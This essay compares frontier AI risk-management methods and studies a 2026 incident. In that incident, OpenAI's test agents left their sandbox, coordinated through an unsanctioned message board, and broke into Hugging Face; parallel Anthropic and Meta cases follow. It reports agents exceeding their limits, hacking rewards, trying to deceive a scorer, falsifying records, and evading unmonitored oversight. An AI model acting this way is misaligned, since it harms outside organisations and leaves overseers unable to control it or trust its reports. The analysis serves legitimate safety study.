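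If AI raises the probability of payment from 30% to 40%, perhaps by helping with negotiations, the yearly total rises to about 51. If it instead raises the probability of collecting data from 90% to 100%, the total rises to only about 43. In general, raising a step's probability from *p* to *q* multiplies the total by *q/p*. Even perfect help with collecting data adds no more than 11%, because attacks rarely fail at that step, while perfect help with payment would more than triple the total. A test that finds a large improvement at an easy step may therefore be less informative about risk than one that finds a modest improvement at the bottleneck.

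AI can also increase risk without changing any one step much. If it made each of the ten steps 10% more likely to succeed (from 50% to 55%, for example), the total would be 2.6 times as high. Doubling the number of attempts would double the total even if skill did not improve.

For defenders, by contrast, halving the probability of any step halves the total probability, whether that step was easy or hard for the attacker. A defender should therefore look for the step whose probability is easiest to halve, which may not be the bottleneck.

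The bottleneck also depends on which harm one wants to prevent. A victim who refuses to pay still suffers the disruption, so the payment step is irrelevant if the aim is to prevent disruption. Without that step, the attack succeeds 6.4% of the time and the hardest step is running code.

### When the steps are connected

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Using averages over all victims instead can be badly misleading, because a victim who is weak at one step is often weak at the next.

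Suppose half the victims are well defended and half are poorly defended. The split in this table is invented, but the averages match three of the steps above.

| Step | Well defended | Poorly defended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Gaining wider permissions | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Reaching other machines | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| All three | 4% | 65% | 34% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 23%, but attackers complete all three steps 34% of the time. Most victims on whom the first step works are poorly defended, so attackers succeed at the later steps more often than average.

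The connection also affects how much AI helps attackers. Suppose AI raises the average success rate for running code from 50% to 60%. If all the gain is against poorly defended victims, where success becomes certain, attackers complete the three steps about 24% more often. If it is all against well-defended victims, the increase is only 6%, because most of those attacks still fail later. Simply multiplying the average success rates would give a 20% increase in both cases.

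Murray and colleagues rightly ask their experts to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, but this is difficult, and much of the background data consists of averages. Their models also leave out some other connections. For instance, a higher success rate would probably attract more criminals, but the number of attackers in the models does not depend on the success rate.

All nine risk models rely on tests of what AI can do, so if an AI system sandbags, or testers fail to bring out its full ability, every estimate is too low. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a failure to have more influence than any other number once someone adds it to the network. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts sandbagging in its lower tier, but it would probably rank highest in a numerical model that included it.

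The nine models also assume that attackers can use AI without restrictions. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor to every model for the chance that attackers get such access. The calculation would then show how much one good safeguard against misuse reduces several kinds of attack.

### Environment, threat source and capability

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the first version of their framework in July 2025. They analyse each risk in three parts. The deployment environment covers where people use a model and what oversight applies there. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, and the enabling capability is what the model would need to be able to do.

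This division is useful because risk can change while the model stays the same. When Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations, its models' environment became less safe even though the models gained no new abilities. A capability threshold would not detect that change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise notes that deployment context gets less systematic attention as a source of risk.

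The framework uses red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. Green models can be deployed routinely with monitoring. Yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is red, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests of 18 models from China, the United States and Europe in seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line. Most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation, but none was yellow for cyberattacks. In biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out yellow for most of the models, and it acknowledged that a stronger conclusion would need detailed threat modelling.

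The tests measured capability much better than the other two parts. The laboratory gave no colour to collusion, in which several AI agents work together to commit fraud, because it could not assess this risk from a model's capability alone. Version 1.5 of the report (2026) adds 17 harder cyberattack scenarios and also tests a defence in which attacking and defending AI systems work to find and repair software flaws.

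The environment matters most when a developer lets anyone download a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese AI developer Z.AI, applies the same three parts to this case and adds a fourth, society's resilience. After an open release, the developer cannot monitor the model's use or withdraw it, and users can train away its safeguards. The same capability is therefore more likely to lead to harm, so the framework recommends more cautious thresholds for testing before release.

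They also identify a common cause of failure. If many applications use the same open model, one flaw in it can make them all fail in related ways, and the developer cannot force anyone to install a fix.

Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable, because a developer can at least switch off a misbehaving model that runs only on its own computers.

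### How far to trust the numbers

Many of the inputs to SaferAI's models are guesses. To estimate the number of ransomware groups, Murray and colleagues started from roughly 700 criminal affiliates (people or groups who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply). They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 80 of those attacked smaller companies. They then counted 40% of the 80 as groups that both lock and steal data, and 29% of those as groups that get in through software flaws, which left about 10. Their sources disagreed widely about the 40%, and if the true share were 80%, the estimated harm would double.

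Using experts does not remove this problem. In an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), cybersecurity experts disagreed widely about how benchmark results translate into risk. In the later study, one expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert ignored the baseline.

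But a company that sets a capability threshold is also guessing how test scores relate to harm, and it usually does not publish the guess. Someone who disputes SaferAI's published 40% can replace it and see how the result changes. In a small check, the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and gave all twelve to one expert to review. The expert objected to all three false ones.

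False precision is a more serious worry. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures in decisions for now, and consider them more useful for comparing risks. Their ranges are very wide. Fewer than one ransomware attempt in 5,000 would end in payment if every step in the table were at the bottom of its range, compared with about one in five if every step were at the top. These extremes are very unlikely if the errors are independent, but less so if one expert is too optimistic about everything. For this reason, each run of the model uses values from a single expert.

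A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to show how much the uncertainty in each affects the result. Raising the probability of running code from the bottom of its range to the top multiplies the result by 4.5, while doing the same for collecting data multiplies it by less than 1.3. A researcher who could study only one of these steps should therefore choose running code.

The ranges describe uncertainty about average harm, so they probably understate the contribution of rare, enormous attacks. Murray and colleagues would model these attacks separately, and anyone who wants to use the method in a frontier safety framework would need to do the same.

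Attackers and defenders also adapt, and SaferAI's models do not include new defences. Suppose attackers have two independent ways into a company, and each works half the time. Attackers who try both succeed 75% of the time. Closing one reduces this only to 50%, because the attackers switch to the other. Researchers can add alternative routes and update the figures, but they will always be somewhat behind the attackers.

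The method has most trouble with harms that have never happened, because there is no baseline from which to calculate an increase. Mylius argues that expert judgement without numbers may be the best approach for such risks, and this is where STPA is strongest. An analyst doesn't need to know how often AI agents deceive auditors to find that no one checks an auditor's decisions. Numbers add more to an analysis of ransomware, which has a long record of attacks.

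### Have companies used such models?

No AI company appears to have based a release decision on any of these outside models. Google tried STPA on the reliability of its online services. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the pilot did not concern dangerous AI.

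Google DeepMind's phase-by-phase cyber assessment of Gemini 3 Pro comes closer to SaferAI's models, although DeepMind devised the analysis itself and measured cost rather than probability. The assessment still shows that a developer can use causal analysis to decide what to test before a release.

Z.AI has gone further than most developers by writing a risk framework with an outside organisation, though Tse and colleagues do not describe any release that the framework changed.

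The work involved is a weak excuse for not trying these methods. One of SaferAI's scenarios can take up to a month of part-time work from scarce experts who know both AI and cybersecurity. But a frontier company could easily staff the pilot Mylius proposes, in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat and compare the results with what the company already knew.

### The four questions

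The three approaches select risks differently. SaferAI chose attacks that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI, which favours familiar dangers. Its researchers do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. Mylius starts from a loss and includes any hazard that could lead to it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory chose threats to public health, national security and social stability that could escalate quickly.

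Only SaferAI ranks risks by expected harm, and only within cybersecurity. A company could not use its figures to decide whether to work on ransomware or biological weapons first. The Shanghai framework covers more areas, but a yellow rating for persuasion does not represent the same amount of harm as a yellow rating for biology. STPA does not rank risks by size, though it can identify the failures that contribute to the most hazards.

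All three describe causal pathways, and they complement one another. A company could use STPA to find the connections, SaferAI's method to estimate the most important ones, and the Shanghai framework to check whether a new setting changes the result.

The Shanghai framework has the clearest decision rule, since a red rating calls for suspension. None of the 18 models in the 2025 tests received a red rating, so those tests did not trigger the rule.

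## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a test of priorities

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's AI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a task on its own, using software tools. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in force throughout, so the incident shows how the company's priorities worked in practice.

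The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI runs such tests to find the limits of what a model can do. It therefore switches off many of the safeguards in the versions customers use and relies on a sandbox to contain the agents.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI never meant to release it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical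 report states that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

### Warnings from May to July

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages on a shared internal service and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent doing this |
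| 27 June | Set off a security alert in the research network | Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, rebuilt the service and revoked credentials |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
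| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp that agents were communicating or why it mattered. But the staff who answered the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, had already identified the improvised message board. That information did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests. US senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a magazine report in which an OpenAI employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. This account is second-hand, though OpenAI's timeline supports it for May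 and June.

The events in May also helped cause the attack. The research model was in training while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a reward, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced agents' use of improvised channels. By not acting in May, the company probably left a security hole open and let a model learn to look for such holes.

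### The ranking behind the gap

OpenAI already had systems that monitored models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. In August, OpenAI said it had focused monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. It considered these "the highest-risk workloads" because they can combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It did not monitor every run in which a model had tools. According to The Next Web, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the escaped model went unmonitored because the company had underestimated what it could do.

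The criterion is sensible because a coding agent inside the company works on real systems, while a test agent attacks a practice target in a sealed environment. But tests ranked lower only on the assumption that the sandbox would contain the agent. Because these tests measured how well a model could break into software, that assumption was weaker for models that scored higher.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead. Suppose coding agents try something forbidden in one run per 100,000 and nothing stops them, while test agents try in one run per 100 and the sandbox stops 99% of attempts. The coding agents then cause one incident per 100,000 runs and the test agents cause ten. Putting coding agents first would be right only if the sandbox stopped more than 99.9% of attempts.

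The purpose of the tests also didn't require OpenAI to leave them unmonitored. Measuring how well a model can attack software requires removing its refusals, but monitoring it without intervening doesn't change its score.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitors it used in its review. An alert also might not have prevented the breach, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test run.

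### Reward hacking and unsolvable tasks

OpenAI names reward hacking as a main cause of the incident. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that scores well, including exploiting loopholes. In a well-known early case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets over and over for points and never finished the race.

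The newer cases are more elaborate. OpenAI asked one agent in training to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test setup, obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

Tasks without a solution gave agents many opportunities to act on the habit. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Yet those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

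A task that was never solved may still be solvable. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the targets can't be attacked through the specified flaw, which would be at least 269 tasks. If so, OpenAI's models produced correct answers to at least 71 tasks that had no legitimate solution. This is possible because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, not how the agent obtained it.

The agents did not know that producing the flag for a task was enough to pass. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce it for any task. But they had read that the scorer would also check their method, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, though it also describes the agents' mistake about the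 scorer.

The difference affects which remedy might work. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them, but giving agents credit for reporting broken tasks might have. OpenAI is now extending this kind of training.

### Persistence and unplanned communication

OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow.

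OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI thinks this habit carried over to agents without the tool. The board then made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of agents. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO", then treated the message as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part. However, Platformer reports that METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent even briefly considered alerting a human.

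### What the categories covered

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an outlier, caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. The table compares these and other causes with the categories in the Preparedness Framework.

| Cause | Closest category | What the category leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at breaking into systems | Cybersecurity (Tracked) | Very little |
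| Persistence | Long-range Autonomy (Research) | It concerns the ability to keep going, not the failure to stop |
| Messages between agents | Undermining Safeguards (Research), in part | It mentions collusion with monitors, not among agents doing separate tasks |
| Attempts to deceive the scorer | Undermining Safeguards (Research), in part | A scorer measures performance and is not primarily a safeguard |
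| Reward hacking | None | It is a tendency, and the categories describe capabilities |
| Unsolvable tasks | None | They are a fault in the test |
| Unmonitored tests | None | They are a gap in the safeguards |

The attempts to deceive the scorer deserve more attention than their place in the table suggests. METR found that agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling an automated scorer, not people. But incident investigators rely on the same records.

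OpenAI came closest to describing the whole combination in the cybersecurity row of its framework, where it warned about models that get past sandboxing or monitoring. But it attached this warning to safeguards for large-scale internal use. It is unclear whether a test counts as such use, although METR says these tests launched tens of thousands of agents.

At that scale, an unlikely combination becomes likely, because only one agent has to start a message board for the others to find it. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one would. OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier also fits poorly with its record, which includes similar behaviour in training in May and a second internal model that regained administrator access on 19 July using material the earlier agents had left behind. The Decoder's *After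 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models did not have to escape from anything, because a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left them connected to the internet. Their instructions said they had no internet access.

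The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 concluded despite the signs that it was still in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third, an internal research model, stopped its attack.

At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational one: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The second account is more convincing, because a misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet but not why one of them carried on after recognising a real company.

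Anthropic had made security a company-wide priority in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have quite different frameworks, but both had monitored the same kind of work poorly.

Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta ran the test with the testing company Irregular. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* reports that Irregular agreed the problem was the one Anthropic had already reported. One supplier's mistake had thus contributed to break-ins by two developers' models, and neither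 developer could have found this common cause by studying only its own models.

Blocked tasks also appeared in two of Anthropic's three incidents, in which Claude had trouble reaching its intended target and looked for another. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they run it.

Anthropic also has experimental evidence that flawed training tasks contribute to such behaviour. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while the same model behaved far better before that training. Anthropic used only environments known to have these flaws, so the experiment shows that such tasks can cause the problem, but not how much they contributed to any actual incident.

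### Failure to diagnose or failure to act

There is a good case that OpenAI knew the danger and failed to act on it. The company had written about models that get past sandboxes, and it had built monitors. A team saw the warning signs in May, and a security tool raised an alarm in June. On this reading, communication and authority broke down. OpenAI largely accepts this and promises clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who responds and who can stop a run.

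The case against the framework is that it directed attention elsewhere and gave staff who followed it closely little reason to treat an unmonitored test as an urgent concern. Its firmest duties depend on capability thresholds, and most apply to a model's release or large-scale use, but the research model was not heading for release. The two categories that best described the model's behaviour were in the lower tier, and no category covered reward hacking.

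METR's investigation doesn't show which of these readings is correct. OpenAI limited it almost entirely to the agents' behaviour in the week of the attack, and excluded the safeguards, the company's response and how the behaviour arose in training. Three researchers spent six days on site and had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some of the attacking agents were copies of that model. The independent evidence about what the agents did is therefore fairly good, but the evidence about why OpenAI let them continue comes mostly from OpenAI.

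The decision on 27 June to let a cybersecurity test continue is the most revealing part of that evidence. Staff knew that agents in the test were using a shared service to communicate and to move through the network. If the only problem had been poor execution, the decision should have broken a rule. OpenAI mentions no such rule, and says it is now developing criteria for which behaviours require escalation. OpenAI had named the danger in its framework, but had not worked out what early signs would look like or what staff should do when they saw them.

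The deeper failure was therefore probably in diagnosis, though execution also failed. Vesely and colleagues distinguish between a correct decision and one that turns out well, and by that standard giving tests a low priority in the spring may have been reasonable even though it turned out badly. Restarting the tests on 7 July is much harder to defend, because OpenAI had already found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service.

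*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. But prosaic measures address the causes OpenAI and METR documented, and better monitoring and solvable tasks might well have prevented this attack. The objection is stronger for future models, which may misbehave for reasons nobody has yet identified.

### What OpenAI changed

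The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but that the incident had shown how urgent they were.

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools. For Astra, which it later judged Critical for cybersecurity, it monitors every use with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it, but the new rule makes pausing the default after such an alert.

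The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Its share of OpenAI's total computing power is unknown, since The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company has not disclosed how much of that total it monitors. If the monitored work made up half of the total, the monitoring would use 10% of it. Overhead this large gives a company good reason to prioritize some workloads for monitoring, and OpenAI still does so by exempting weaker models from the requirement.

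Wider coverage is only part of the solution. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood researcher had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI concluded in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later, it still judged Astra's safeguards under the existing framework, though it also applied lessons from the incident.

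### The four questions

OpenAI includes a risk in its framework only if the risk could lead to severe harm, and the Hugging Face intrusion fell far below that level. A severity filter can therefore miss an event that matters because of what it shows about the company's control over its models.

The most important ranking in July was of workloads rather than risks. OpenAI used it to decide where to run monitors. The framework does not include this ranking, so an outsider reading the framework could not have questioned it.

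OpenAI's account of the incident's causes is more detailed than anything in its framework. It connects training, faulty tasks, persistence and communication, but OpenAI mostly does not estimate how much each contributed. Rerunning the tests with only solvable tasks, or with no way for agents to communicate, would help measure this. OpenAI has measured one such effect, finding that a model can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when it is given the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses.

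The old ranking led OpenAI to leave these tests unmonitored. In response to the incident, OpenAI changed what it monitors and when it pauses, but it set out the new rules in blog posts and a technical report rather than in the framework that is supposed to govern its most serious risks. Until OpenAI adds the rules to the framework, it can relax them without revising that document.
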